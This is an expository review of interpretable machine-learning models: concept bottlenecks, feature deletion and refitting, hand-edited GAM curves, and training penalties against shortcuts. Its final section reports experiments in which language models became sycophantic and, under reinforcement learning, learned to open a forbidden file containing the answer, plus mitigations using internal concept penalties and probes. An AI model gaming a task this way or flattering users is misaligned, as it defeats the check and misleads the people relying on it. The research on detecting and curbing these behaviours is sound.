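The argument is harder to apply to photographs. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but says designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. A pixel has no useful meaning by itself, so someone has to supply the concepts, and those concepts may not be enough to predict the label.

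### Choosing among equally accurate models

Another reason to expect readable models to be accurate is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Researchers use the term Rashomon set for all the models whose loss is at most a small tolerance ε above that of a good reference model. If the set is large and varied, some of its models may rely on reasons that people find acceptable.

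Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, searched this set for varied models. They trained ten concept bottleneck models together, penalizing similar concept scores and allowing a tolerance of about 1.5 percentage points for both label and concept accuracy. On animal photographs with 85 concepts, the models' top-ten lists included 59 different concepts between them, compared with 43 for models trained separately from random starting points. One of the new models gave "jungle" a lot of weight when identifying deer, and another gave it less, so a reviewer who objected to the use of "jungle" could switch models without retraining.

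Choosing between similarly accurate models can affect fairness as well as explanations. Ten models with similar accuracy on celebrity photographs had equal opportunity gaps ranging from 0.001 to 0.059. This gap is the difference between two groups in how often a model correctly recognises positive cases. The fairest model by this measure could be chosen with almost no loss of accuracy.

The tolerance was set relative to another concept bottleneck model, so these results don't show that readable models can match unrestricted ones. If the concepts are incomplete and their scores can't leak other information, every model in the set may be less accurate than an ordinary network. Choosing a model for its reasons also changes what the deployed system relies on, just as editing does. Comparing accuracy won't reveal the change, because the set includes only models with nearly equal accuracy. Feng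 and colleagues warn that people could cherry-pick a convenient model afterwards. They suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance, checking models for misleading concepts and reporting the whole set.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong concepts

A model can also keep its accuracy and a short list of concepts by using concepts that aren't there. To detect this, Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combine three numbers. Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive for an image. Precision is the share of active concepts that human annotators also marked as present. Accuracy is the share of correct labels. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

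clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

The harmonic mean is low if any of the three is low, so high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts. Panousis and Marcos tested models on bird photographs with 312 attributes, using annotations of individual photographs instead of species-wide labels. Some models learned to detect the attributes from these annotations. Others used ratings from CLIP. The researchers then trained each model to select a few concepts per image, with several selection methods. These are three of the results:

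| Source of concepts, selection method | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations, random on/off switches | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, random on/off switches | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.38 |
| CLIP, penalty on the number of active concepts | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |

The first two models are almost equally accurate and select about the same number of concepts, but more than half of the concepts the first model selects are correct, compared with less than a fifth for the second. Their scores on the usual measure of concept accuracy are close, at 90.2 and 87.1 percent, because most attributes are absent from most birds. The third model is the most accurate, but it selects about 51 concepts for each photograph, of which roughly 8 are correct. Choosing the clearest model over the most accurate one lowers accuracy by 5.7 points on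 birds and 8.7 points on a dataset of scenes.

Panousis and Marcos also tested whether clarity correlates with people's trust in a model. Fifty participants each saw 30 images, along with the concepts a model had selected and how much each concept contributed. They rated whether the model had classified each image correctly, on a scale from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right. A model's trust score was its average rating. Across models, trust had a correlation of 0.97 with clarity, 0.94 with precision and 0.63 with sparsity. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.47, which was not statistically significant.

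Participants clearly noticed when the listed concepts didn't fit the picture. But judging by the reported significance levels, the study compared only eight models, too few to establish that clarity predicts trust better than precision alone does. The trust score measures how confident people were that a model was right, not how often their judgements were correct. Participants didn't trust more accurate models more, so these explanations may be a poor guide to when a model is right.

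Clarity doesn't measure leakage within a score either. These models select which concepts are active, then pass those concepts' soft scores to the label predictor. Clarity counts an active concept as correct if it is present in the image, even if its exact score also encodes the label. It also requires human annotations.

### When restricting a model lowers its accuracy

The same restriction can cost almost nothing on one dataset and most of a model's accuracy on another. Alshami and colleagues, who compared hard and soft scores in *CBM-Bench*, found very different losses on their three datasets:

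| Images | Concepts for each class | Ordinary network | Soft scores | Hard scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 0.56 | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| PartImageNet | 0.25 | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |
| Pascal-Part | 4 | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |

On PartImageNet, the hard models were 98 percent accurate on concepts, so poor concept detection doesn't explain their low label accuracy. The dataset has only 40 named parts for 158 classes, too few to identify the class even when the true value of every part is known. Pascal-Part has far more concepts for each class, but restricting its models to hard scores still lowered their label accuracy. Different classes often share the same parts, so even a long list of parts may not be enough to tell them apart.

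The result for birds depends on the species-wide labels, so it does not show that strict bottlenecks preserve accuracy in general. These labels give every species its own description, which guarantees that the concepts are sufficient to identify the species. Saralajew and colleagues found much lower accuracy with the annotators' own labels. Alshami and colleagues also tested the bird models on artificial images in which one attribute had been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 percent of cases, which was worse than chance. This suggests that they had partly memorised the species descriptions.

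Removing concepts from a complete list can lower a model's accuracy. In experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, a jointly trained standard model with all 112 concepts was 71.0 percent accurate on birds, against 71.2 percent for an ordinary network. With about a quarter of the concepts, its accuracy fell to 56.5 percent. On animals, cutting the list to about a tenth lowered accuracy from 87.5 to 76.3 percent. The CEM, which can leak information through its vectors, lost only 2.3 points on birds and 1.0 on animals.

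Alshami and colleagues also combined leakage, impurity and poor grounding into a score for the risk of intervening on a model. Poor grounding means that the evidence for a concept comes from outside the relevant part of the image. Hard models tended to be safer than soft ones but less accurate, sometimes much less. The score is a rough guide because it gives the three measures equal weight, and it doesn't measure what happens when someone corrects a concept.

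The loss can also be modest. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a system that judges pain from sheep's faces. Its bottleneck passes only eight numbers, based on a scale of facial expressions, to a three-way decision. The system's agreement with the correct answers, measured by kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.524, compared with 0.578 for a model without this bottleneck and 0.609 for one that gave no explanation. These differences are about as large as the variation between test runs, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

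Before restricting a model, designers can estimate how much accuracy it will lose. They train a label predictor on the true concept values and compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary network. If the predictor is much less accurate, a strict bottleneck will probably lose accuracy too, unless someone finds better concepts. A small gap is encouraging only if the annotations describe what is visible in each image, because annotations copied from the class will make almost any list of concepts look complete.

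## Deleting concepts and redrawing feature effects by hand

Restricting a model to readable concepts affects everything it bases its predictions on. Often, though, a reviewer objects to just one concept or feature, and deletes it or changes its effect by hand. The result depends on whether anyone refits the rest of the model afterwards.

### Deleting one of two correlated features

Suppose that a model predicts a quantity y that is exactly the sum of two features:

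y = x₁ + x₂

Each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The variance of y is therefore 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. The model gives each feature a weight of 1, so it explains all of this variance. A reviewer then deletes x₂ because it is hard to justify to customers.

Without refitting, the model's prediction is x₁ alone. Its error is x₂, which has variance 1, so the model explains 1 − 1/3.6 = 0.72 of the variance in y.

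Refitting sets the weight on x₁ to the value that minimizes the average squared error. This is the covariance of y and x₁ divided by the variance of x₁, or 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The error becomes x₂ − 0.8x₁, which has a variance of 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so the model explains 1 − 0.36/3.6 = 0.90 of the variance in y.

| Model | Prediction | Variance explained | Average rise in prediction per unit of x₂ | Variance explained if the correlation later falls to 0 |
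|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x₁ + x₂ | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| x₂ deleted | x₁ | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| x₂ deleted, then refitted | 1.8x₁ | 0.90 | 1.44 | 0.18 |

Refitting hides most of the loss and moves the model's reliance to x₁. Of the new weight of 1.8, only 1 reflects what x₁ itself contributes to y. The other 0.8 comes from using x₁ as the best guess at x₂, so x₁ now carries most of the deleted feature's influence. A reviewer who deleted x₂ to stop it affecting people would have achieved little, because someone whose x₂ is one unit higher still gets a prediction 1.44 higher on average, 80 percent of the original difference. A penalty applied during training can move reliance in the same way.

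The last column shows the risk of using a proxy. If the two features stop being correlated after the model is deployed, the refitted model explains much less than it would have without refitting. Refitting is better only if the correlation stays above 0.4.

### Letting people choose what to prune

In a post-hoc concept bottleneck model with a linear label predictor, a reviewer can remove a concept from the reasons for predicting a class by setting one weight to zero. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether people can improve a model this way without refitting it.

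The study used nine tasks, each with five classes of photograph, and gave one class in each task a misleading background. In one task, for example, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test photographs did not. Thirty machine-learning researchers and practitioners edited a model for each task. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and were told to remove any that might hurt accuracy in the real world. They did not know what the misleading background was, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine tasks. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per task.

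Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared these edits with three alternatives. One removed the same number of concepts at random from the same ten. Another used the test photographs to find the most helpful concept to remove, then the next most helpful, and so on. The third retrained the label predictor on photographs of the new kind. These are the average accuracies on the affected class:

| Model | Unedited | Random removal | People's choices | Step-by-step search | Retrained |
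|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Concepts and a side channel | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

People achieved about half the gain from retraining and did almost as well as the search, although they had no test photographs. All 30 people raised accuracy on average across the tasks, but only eight raised it in every task. Their choices also did much better than random removal, so the concept names must have carried some information about what the scores responded to, unlike invented names for random concepts.

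The gains varied widely. In the concepts-only model, accuracy rose from 52.0 to 78.7 percent on keyboards and from 62.0 to 77.7 percent on cars, which all had snow around them in training. It rose only from 58.0 to 60.7 percent on paintings and from 42.0 to 45.9 percent on televisions. The search also raised accuracy little on paintings and televisions, so apparently few of the ten concepts on display were worth removing.

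Pruning helped because the test photographs differed from the training photographs. In training, a cat was a reliable sign of a keyboard, so removing "cat" would probably lower accuracy on new photographs like the training ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report accuracy only for photographs without the misleading background.

In a separate experiment with ten tasks, they removed the misleading concept themselves. Setting its weight to zero raised average accuracy from 65.6 to 68.6 percent but lowered it in three tasks. This kind of deletion reduces the affected class's score relative to the other classes, even for photographs that clearly show the affected class. To correct for this, they scaled up the remaining positive weights to restore the original total. For example, if "dog" has a weight of 3 for the class "table" and two other concepts have weights of 2 and 1, those two weights become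 4 and 2 after "dog" is deleted. With this correction, average accuracy rose to 75.0 percent, and no task did worse than before the edit.

Scaling also gives the deleted concept's influence to the remaining concepts, but in proportion to their existing weights. Refitting would favour concepts correlated with "dog", such as "fur", and so could bring back much of what the reviewer had removed.

The second model's side channel connects the network's activations directly to the label. In the experiment with ten tasks, this model gained less than the first from the same edits, rising from 65.7 to 71.3 percent after deletion and scaling. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the side channel still held information about the deleted concept. In the user study, though, the two models gained almost equally. Reviewers cannot tell from the concept weights whether a side channel exists, because training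 adds it after fixing those weights.

### Filtering concepts at almost no cost

Deleting concepts for the sake of readability doesn't always reduce accuracy. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 to suggest concepts for each class and used CLIP's ratings of the images in place of human annotations. They then applied five filters, which removed:

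- names of more than 30 characters
- names too similar to a class name
- near-duplicates of other concepts
- concepts that CLIP hardly detected in the training images
- concepts that the model had failed to learn

The filters were meant to make explanations clearer and the model smaller, and the researchers expected them to reduce accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, filtering reduced the number of concepts from 177 to 142, and accuracy fell from 86.56 to 86.26 percent. On ImageNet, the model with all five filters had 4,380 concepts and 71.89 percent accuracy. Removing any one filter other than the near-duplicate filter added between 82 and 967 concepts, but accuracy stayed between 71.88 and 71.93 percent. Without the near-duplicate filter, accuracy was 70.90 percent, perhaps because the fitting program did not work as well with 6,515 concepts.

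This is what the two-feature example predicts, because Oikarinen and colleagues fit the label predictor after filtering. If the two features have correlation ρ, a model refitted without one of them explains (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance, which is 99.5 percent for near-duplicates with ρ = 0.99. The ImageNet model also computes more than 4,000 scores from 2,048 activations, so removing a few hundred scores may not lose any information.

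The explanations changed far more than the accuracy did. For the class "automobile" in CIFAR-10, the three largest weights in the unfiltered model belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". In the filtered model, the largest belonged to concepts such as four wheels and a steering wheel. The new explanation is better because it no longer relies on synonyms for the class, but accuracy alone can't show that the score for "four wheels" depends on wheels. When Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 generate a new concept list for ImageNet, accuracy was 71.89 percent, against an average of 71.95 percent with the original list, yet the two models could give quite different concepts and weights for the same image.

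They also edited some weights in the ImageNet model by hand, without refitting. They looked for a mistake in which the concept scores seemed right but the weights led to the wrong class, and chose a concept that should have favoured the right class. They then added Δw to the concept's weight for the right class and subtracted it from the weight for the wrong one:

Δw = (gap + margin) / (2 × concept score)

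The gap is how far the wrong class is ahead, and the margin is how far ahead the right class should end up. In one image, the model had mistaken a hamper for a shopping basket. Hampers are more often woven, so the researchers chose the concept "made of rope or string". If the gap were 1.2, the margin 0.6 and the concept score 3, each weight would change by 0.3.

An edit like this also affects every other image with a high or low score for the concept. Five edits changed ten of 4.5 million weights. They corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 others wrong, which raised overall accuracy from 71.98 to 72.02 percent. Among the 500 images from the ten classes involved, accuracy rose by 4.2 points. The researchers reported five edits that had turned out to help, so the result doesn't show how well a typical edit would do.

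### Redrawing the curve for one feature

Instead of deleting a feature, an expert can change its effect over part of its range. This is easiest in a generalised additive model, the type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, because the features' curves simply add up:

g(prediction) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

For a yes-or-no outcome, g is the logit, so each curve raises or lowers the log-odds. Suppose a patient's total is −1.8, including −0.3 from asthma. The predicted risk is then 14 percent. If a doctor sets the asthma curve to zero, the total becomes −1.5 and the risk rises to 18 percent.

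Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool that displays these curves. The user can select a stretch of a curve and drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it, set it to zero, or make it rise or fall steadily. For a steady rise, the software finds the rising curve closest to the original, giving more weight to ranges with more patients.

A physician on the team used the tool on a model that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's data covered 26,564 children. Predicted risk was generally higher for children with very low or very high temperatures, as it should be, but it also had a peak near 96°F with no physiological explanation. The physician replaced the peak with a straight line. Predicted risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had given these children fever medicine and waited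 to see whether it worked. The physician levelled the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

The breathing-rate curve fluctuated where it should only have risen. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a flat stretch that the physician considered meaningful because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe moderately fast without having sepsis. The physician therefore used the steady-rise tool, which kept the flat stretch.

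These edits also reflected the physician's preference for a false alarm over a missed case of sepsis. Very low blood pressure readings are often measurement errors, and the model gave them a lower risk than moderately low ones. The physician raised that risk. Very high readings are mostly errors too, but the model's predicted risk jumped for those, and the physician left the jump in place. Wang and colleagues note that for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, an expert might make the opposite choice.

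### Who an edit affects

Redrawing a curve affects some groups of people more than others. When Wang and colleagues raised the predicted pneumonia risk of patients over 100, the change disproportionately affected women, because women live longer on average. Someone who looked only at the age curve would not have known this.

GAM Changer compares the people in the range a user has selected with everyone in the training data, one feature at a time. It calculates how often each value of a feature occurs in both groups, then measures the distance between the two sets of frequencies. If women make up half of all patients but three quarters of those selected, the frequencies are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25), and the distance is √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35. The tool lists the features with the greatest distances first. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with house prices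 in Iowa. A user who changes the effect of high building quality will mostly change the predicted prices of newer houses. Quality is also strongly related to garage size and neighbourhood.

The list shows who an edit affects, but users must still decide whether the effect is acceptable. It could also miss combinations, such as older women with diabetes, if age, sex and diabetes each look ordinary on their own.

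The seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model disagreed about what to edit. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a slightly lower score than those with a little. Five thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one because they did not want to punish people for having no debt, and the other because they expected different features, such as the number of open accounts, to reflect inexperience. But unless the model is refitted, those features keep their old curves and don't make up for what the edit removes.

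Some of the data scientists already removed features from their models when they saw odd patterns. Another thought that retraining a model until it learned the expected trends was more objective than redrawing a curve. Retraining can move influence to features that nobody has checked, as in the two-feature example, even though it may look more neutral. Redrawing by hand changes only the curve the expert edits, and its effect on accuracy is easier to see.

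### Rewriting a model's rules

An expert can also rewrite the whole explanation. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with decision trees, which are flowcharts of rules such as "if the living area is above a certain size, predict a high price". The software converts a tree someone wrote into an equivalent neural network, so editing the explanation changes the model.

The researchers created a conflict between the model's rules and the guidelines its users received. For each of three tasks (predicting income, house prices and heart disease), they split the data into two parts with different patterns, trained the model on one part, and gave participants a guideline rule learned from the other. Of the 43 participants, 15 could only read the model's rules, 14 could write their own, and 14 could also ask the software to improve the rules they had written by adjusting thresholds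 or reorganising the tree.

| | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with software help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the model's training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on data like the guideline's | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to turn the model's rules into the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Success at predicting the model's heart disease outputs, with its rules on view | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

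Editing by hand brought the model closer to the guideline and made it easier to predict, but lowered its accuracy by 19 points on data like its training data. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the data the model will be used on. The study can't settle this, because the researchers chose the guideline and made it conflict with the model. The results for guideline accuracy also varied a lot between tasks, and the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant.

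People may accept lower accuracy for rules they agree with. In a preliminary study with 14 participants, most preferred to write rules that followed their own reasoning, although the guideline was more accurate. One said that focusing on accuracy led to illogical choices. Participants could predict an edited model well partly because they had written its rules, so their success doesn't show that the rules were good.

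With the software's help, participants recovered about half of the lost accuracy and cut editing time from 7.2 to 3.4 minutes, but the distance from the guideline roughly doubled. Participants accepted about 90 percent of the suggested changes. Chen and colleagues report that one participant objected when the software dropped bathrooms and bedrooms from the house-price rules, and another stopped insisting on the age of the house after the software kept rejecting it. As in the two-feature example, fitting the model to data after an edit changed which features it relied on, but here participants could see the changes in the tree.

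### Does a readable name make an edit safer?

In all these cases, reviewers choose what to edit based on the name of a concept or feature. They might expect an edit to a clearly named part of a model to leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) tests this expectation in a small language model whose internal units are designed to be readable. Each unit combines two detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Some units respond to "A and B", and others to "A and not B". Training pushes these values close to 0 or 1, which Oskin calls crisp.

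Oskin distinguishes what a unit detects from what it writes, which is the words it makes more likely when active. After training, 78 percent of the detectors in the model's feed-forward layers were crisp and responded to their input. But a standard method could match what a unit wrote to a nameable category of words for only 39 percent of units. A correction for each layer raised this to 65 percent.

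To test edits, Oskin changed a unit's output weights so that the unit promoted a chosen word, and adjusted each edit's strength until every edit had the same effect where its unit was active. Oskin then measured how much the model's predictions changed at positions where the unit was inactive, and counted an edit as more local if they changed less.

Edits to crisp units caused much less unwanted change. Across 294 units, crispness had a rank correlation of −0.56 with unwanted change, and the median unwanted change was about 370 times smaller for the crispest units than for the least crisp. Edits to units with nameable outputs tended to cause more unwanted change, with a rank correlation of +0.48.

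A unit's layer may explain part of both results. The crisp units were mostly in deep layers and the least crisp ones mostly in the first layer, and the share of nameable units also varied by layer. The results come from a single training run of a model with 125 million parameters, far smaller than current commercial models. Even so, they don't support the idea that a unit with a readable name is safe to edit.

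The readable network's advantage over an ordinary network of the same size also depended on depth. Unwanted change was only 1.4 times smaller in the first three layers, but 184 times smaller in the seventh to ninth. The total change across all positions was similar in the two networks, but in the readable one it was more concentrated where the unit was active.

When Oskin switched off any one "A and B" unit, the model's prediction error typically stayed the same, but switching off all of them raised it by 0.65 nats. In the first layer, a few combinations accounted for most of the effect, and about 180 units computed each of them. In the deep layers, abstract concepts were spread across many units, and no single unit could reproduce them. A reviewer who deleted one unit because of its name would therefore leave many copies in the first layer, or remove only a fragment of a concept in the deep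 layers.

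## Training a model to stop using unwanted reasons

A reviewer can set a curve or a linear weight to zero by hand, but most neural networks have no single number that controls the influence of a background or a word. Researchers can instead add an explanation to the training objective, so that training reduces the unwanted feature's influence. Training also adjusts the rest of the model, so the model can shift its reliance to other features, just as it can when someone deletes a feature and refits.

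### A penalty for wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient as the explanation. It measures how much the output would change if one input, such as the brightness of a pixel, changed slightly. A person marks the inputs that shouldn't matter in a mask A, which is 1 for a forbidden input and 0 for any other. Training then minimises

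loss = label error + λ₁ × Σ (A × input gradient)² + λ₂ × Σ (weight)²

The paper calls the first term "right answers" and the second "right reasons". The "right reasons" term adds up the squared gradients with respect to all forbidden inputs, over all training examples. The third is a standard term that keeps the network's weights small.

To test the method, Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was 55 percent accurate on the test images. When the mask covered the squares, accuracy rose to about 96 percent, the level of a network trained on the original digits. Ross and colleagues warn against choosing λ₁ by accuracy on held-out images that contain the same misleading squares. They suggest a value that makes the first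 two terms of the loss similar in size.

In another experiment, either of two rules could separate the classes perfectly: whether the four corner pixels matched, or whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. With a penalty on the corners, it switched to the top row, and with weaker penalties it used a mixture of both. Ross and colleagues developed this into a method for finding alternative models by training one, penalising whatever it relied on, and training another. An expert can then choose among accurate models that rely on different features.

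The two-feature model from the previous section, y = x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.8, shows the shift in numbers. In a linear model, the gradient for x₂ is simply its weight, w₂, so training with a penalty minimises the average squared error plus λw₂². The best weights are

w₂ = 0.36 / (0.36 + λ)

w₁ = 1 + 0.8 × (1 − w₂)

Without a penalty, both weights are 1. With λ = 0.36, w₂ falls to 0.5 and w₁ rises to 1.4. With λ = 3.6, w₂ is 0.09 and w₁ is 1.73. As λ grows, w₂ approaches 0 and w₁ approaches 1.8, the same weights as deleting x₂ and refitting.

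### Penalties when nobody can name the shortcut

A mask is useful only if someone knows what to forbid. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied models that combine known concepts with features extracted by a pretrained network. Some of the extracted features are unnamed causes of the outcome. Others are shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but not when conditions change. Nobody can tell the two apart in advance, so the simplest penalties apply to all the extracted features and leave the known concepts alone. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares.

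L1 penalties are popular because they set many weights to zero, which makes a model easier to read. But they can favour a shortcut that summarises several unnamed causes. Suppose that the outcome is the sum of two independent causes, u₁ + u₂, and that a shortcut s equals the same sum throughout the training data. These three models all fit the data perfectly:

| Weight on u₁ | Weight on u₂ | Weight on s | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
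|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when the model relies on the shortcut alone, because one weight then replaces two. An L1 penalty would therefore make a model that had used the real causes switch to the shortcut. If s later varied as much as before but independently of the causes, that model's average squared error would be twice that of always predicting the mean. The L2 penalty is lowest for the model in the middle row, which uses all three features.

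Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in synthetic data where the shortcut was correlated with unnamed causes. The L1 penalty put all the weight on the shortcut. To measure reliance, they gave the model 100 random values of the shortcut and recorded how much its output varied. The variation rose with L1, L2 and a third penalty, EYE, which combines the two in a way meant to favour known concepts.

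An L2 penalty can sometimes increase a shortcut's weight, although the paper states that it can't. Suppose the outcome equals a single cause u, a shortcut s has a correlation of 0.8 with u, and u and s both have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 on u and 0 on s. Adding the sum of squared weights to the average squared error changes them to 0.40 and 0.24, because an L2 penalty tends to spread weight across correlated features. An L1 penalty would keep the shortcut's weight at zero here. Which penalty is safer therefore depends on how the shortcut is related to the causes, which is unknown.

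The L1 and L2 penalties worked in linear models when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. They don't apply to those concepts, so a model can reduce its penalty by using the concepts instead of the shortcut. But the penalties didn't work even in this case when Hong and colleagues applied them to the first layer of a neural network, perhaps because later layers can amplify a small weight.

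One method succeeded on all three kinds of synthetic data. It penalises features more heavily the smaller their estimated effect on the outcome. However, the researchers supplied these estimates themselves, setting them to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else. These values penalised the shortcut a thousand times as heavily as the other features, and choosing them required knowing which feature was the shortcut, which is usually unknown.

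Results on real data were mixed. On coloured digits, a suitable penalty greatly reduced reliance on colour. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the shortcut was negation words. Penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on those words also made the predictions worse, perhaps because they suppressed real evidence too.

### Suppressing one shortcut can expose another

Images often contain several shortcuts at once. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, made pictures of city and country cars, each with a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95 percent of training images. Many methods, including some designed to combat shortcuts, reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on the other.

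*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that removing one shortcut can move errors between groups of images even if the remaining shortcut gets no extra weight. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence worth 2 points from the bird, 3 from the background and 2.5 from a watermark. If only the watermark is misleading, the total is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the answer is right. After training removes the influence of the background, which had happened to offset the watermark, the total is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the answer is wrong.

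Alavi tested this on photographs of birds by randomising the shortcuts in the training images, not by penalising explanations. Randomising the background raised accuracy on the worst group of images from 66.5 to 93.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 percent. Randomising the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8 percent, but lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9 to 86.2 percent. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 percent. In a separate test with eight artificial shortcuts, removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

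A fall in accuracy on one group therefore does not prove that reliance on the other shortcut has grown. In Alavi's mathematical model, the shortcuts are independent once the label is known, so the weight of the remaining shortcut stays the same. In the two-feature model, the remaining weight grows because x₁ helps predict what x₂ contributed. In both cases, testing only for the suppressed shortcut would miss the problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, criticises the usual evaluations for checking only known shortcuts and not whether the model uses relevant features.

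### Penalising concepts inside the network

Pixel masks can't easily cover a concept such as flattery, which has no fixed location in the input. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, apply penalties to a network's activations instead. They distinguish relying on a concept from expressing it, which means that the concept is present in the model's outputs or activations. For example, a chatbot should rely on the concept of harmfulness when it refuses a dangerous request, but its answer shouldn't express anything harmful.

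To penalise reliance, they first estimate the concept's direction v, usually as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. The simplest version of the penalty is

penalty = average of (gradient of the output with respect to the activations · v)²

The product inside the brackets measures how much the output changes when the activations move slightly in the direction v. Some other versions also account for how strongly the concept is present. Others swap the concept's value with that of another example and measure the change in the output.

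Fel and colleagues tested these penalties on 2,066 training images in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so either the bird or the background was enough to predict the label. To separate the two, they estimated v from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The penalties raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 51.6 percent to between 93 and 97.7 percent.

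The choice of direction affected accuracy. In a version where most of the network stayed fixed, worst-group accuracy was about 90 percent using the difference between averages and about 80 percent using the direction from a probe trained to detect the background. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be less effective for controlling the concept's influence.

The task was to recognise a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. All the training patients with the condition had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it, and none of the others did. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3 percent with ordinary training and 56.0 percent with training on balanced data. Penalising the drain's direction closed most of this gap. The researchers also asked a language model to pick suspicious features from a sparse autoencoder, without giving it drain labels. It selected tubes, heart-monitor leads, printed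 text and image borders, and penalising these matched or exceeded balanced training in several cases. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points.

Another experiment used language models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. During training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the models had become more sycophantic, meaning they more often abandoned an answer when a user challenged it. A language model judged fewer than 1 percent of the training examples to be sycophantic, and removing suspicious pairs helped little. Fel and colleagues instead penalised how much the model's preference between two responses depended on a sycophancy direction. This kept sycophancy close to its earlier level while preserving the gains in general ability. Only one version of the penalty worked this well, and some others did little better than slowing down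 training.

Penalizing expression also changed behaviour. A language model solving arithmetic puzzles could open a forbidden file that contained the target number. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15 to 100 percent. Subtracting an internal score for this behaviour from the reward nearly eliminated the behaviour, and the model solved 96 to 98 percent of puzzles without opening the file.

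However, the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, and the researchers also counted solutions that exploited this as honest, so some of the improvement may have come from replacing one shortcut with another. The benefit carried over to chess puzzles the model hadn't trained on, where it opened a forbidden file in at most 0.4 percent of attempts, compared with 30 percent before any of this training.

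### Where a penalised concept goes

The penalty can be low for several reasons. The model may have stopped relying on the concept while still representing it in the same direction, which is the intended result. Fel and colleagues also observed cases where the concept moved to a different direction, vanished from the layer, or persisted in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't read but later layers can still use.

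Besides testing the probe used in training, Fel and colleagues therefore train a new linear probe on the changed model, then a nonlinear one. They can also look at other layers or use a separate model to judge the inputs and outputs. In most of their experiments, a new linear probe recovered the concept. After the sycophancy training, for example, the original direction's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new probe was perfect.

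The original probe often remained usable too, depending on how its score was used in training. Training can use the score only as a reward, which makes some responses more likely and others less likely, or it can also pass gradients through the score, which adjusts the activations directly to lower it. In the puzzle experiment, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98 to 57 percent when gradients passed through its score, but stayed at 87 to 90 percent when they did not. New probes reached 97 to 98 percent in both cases.

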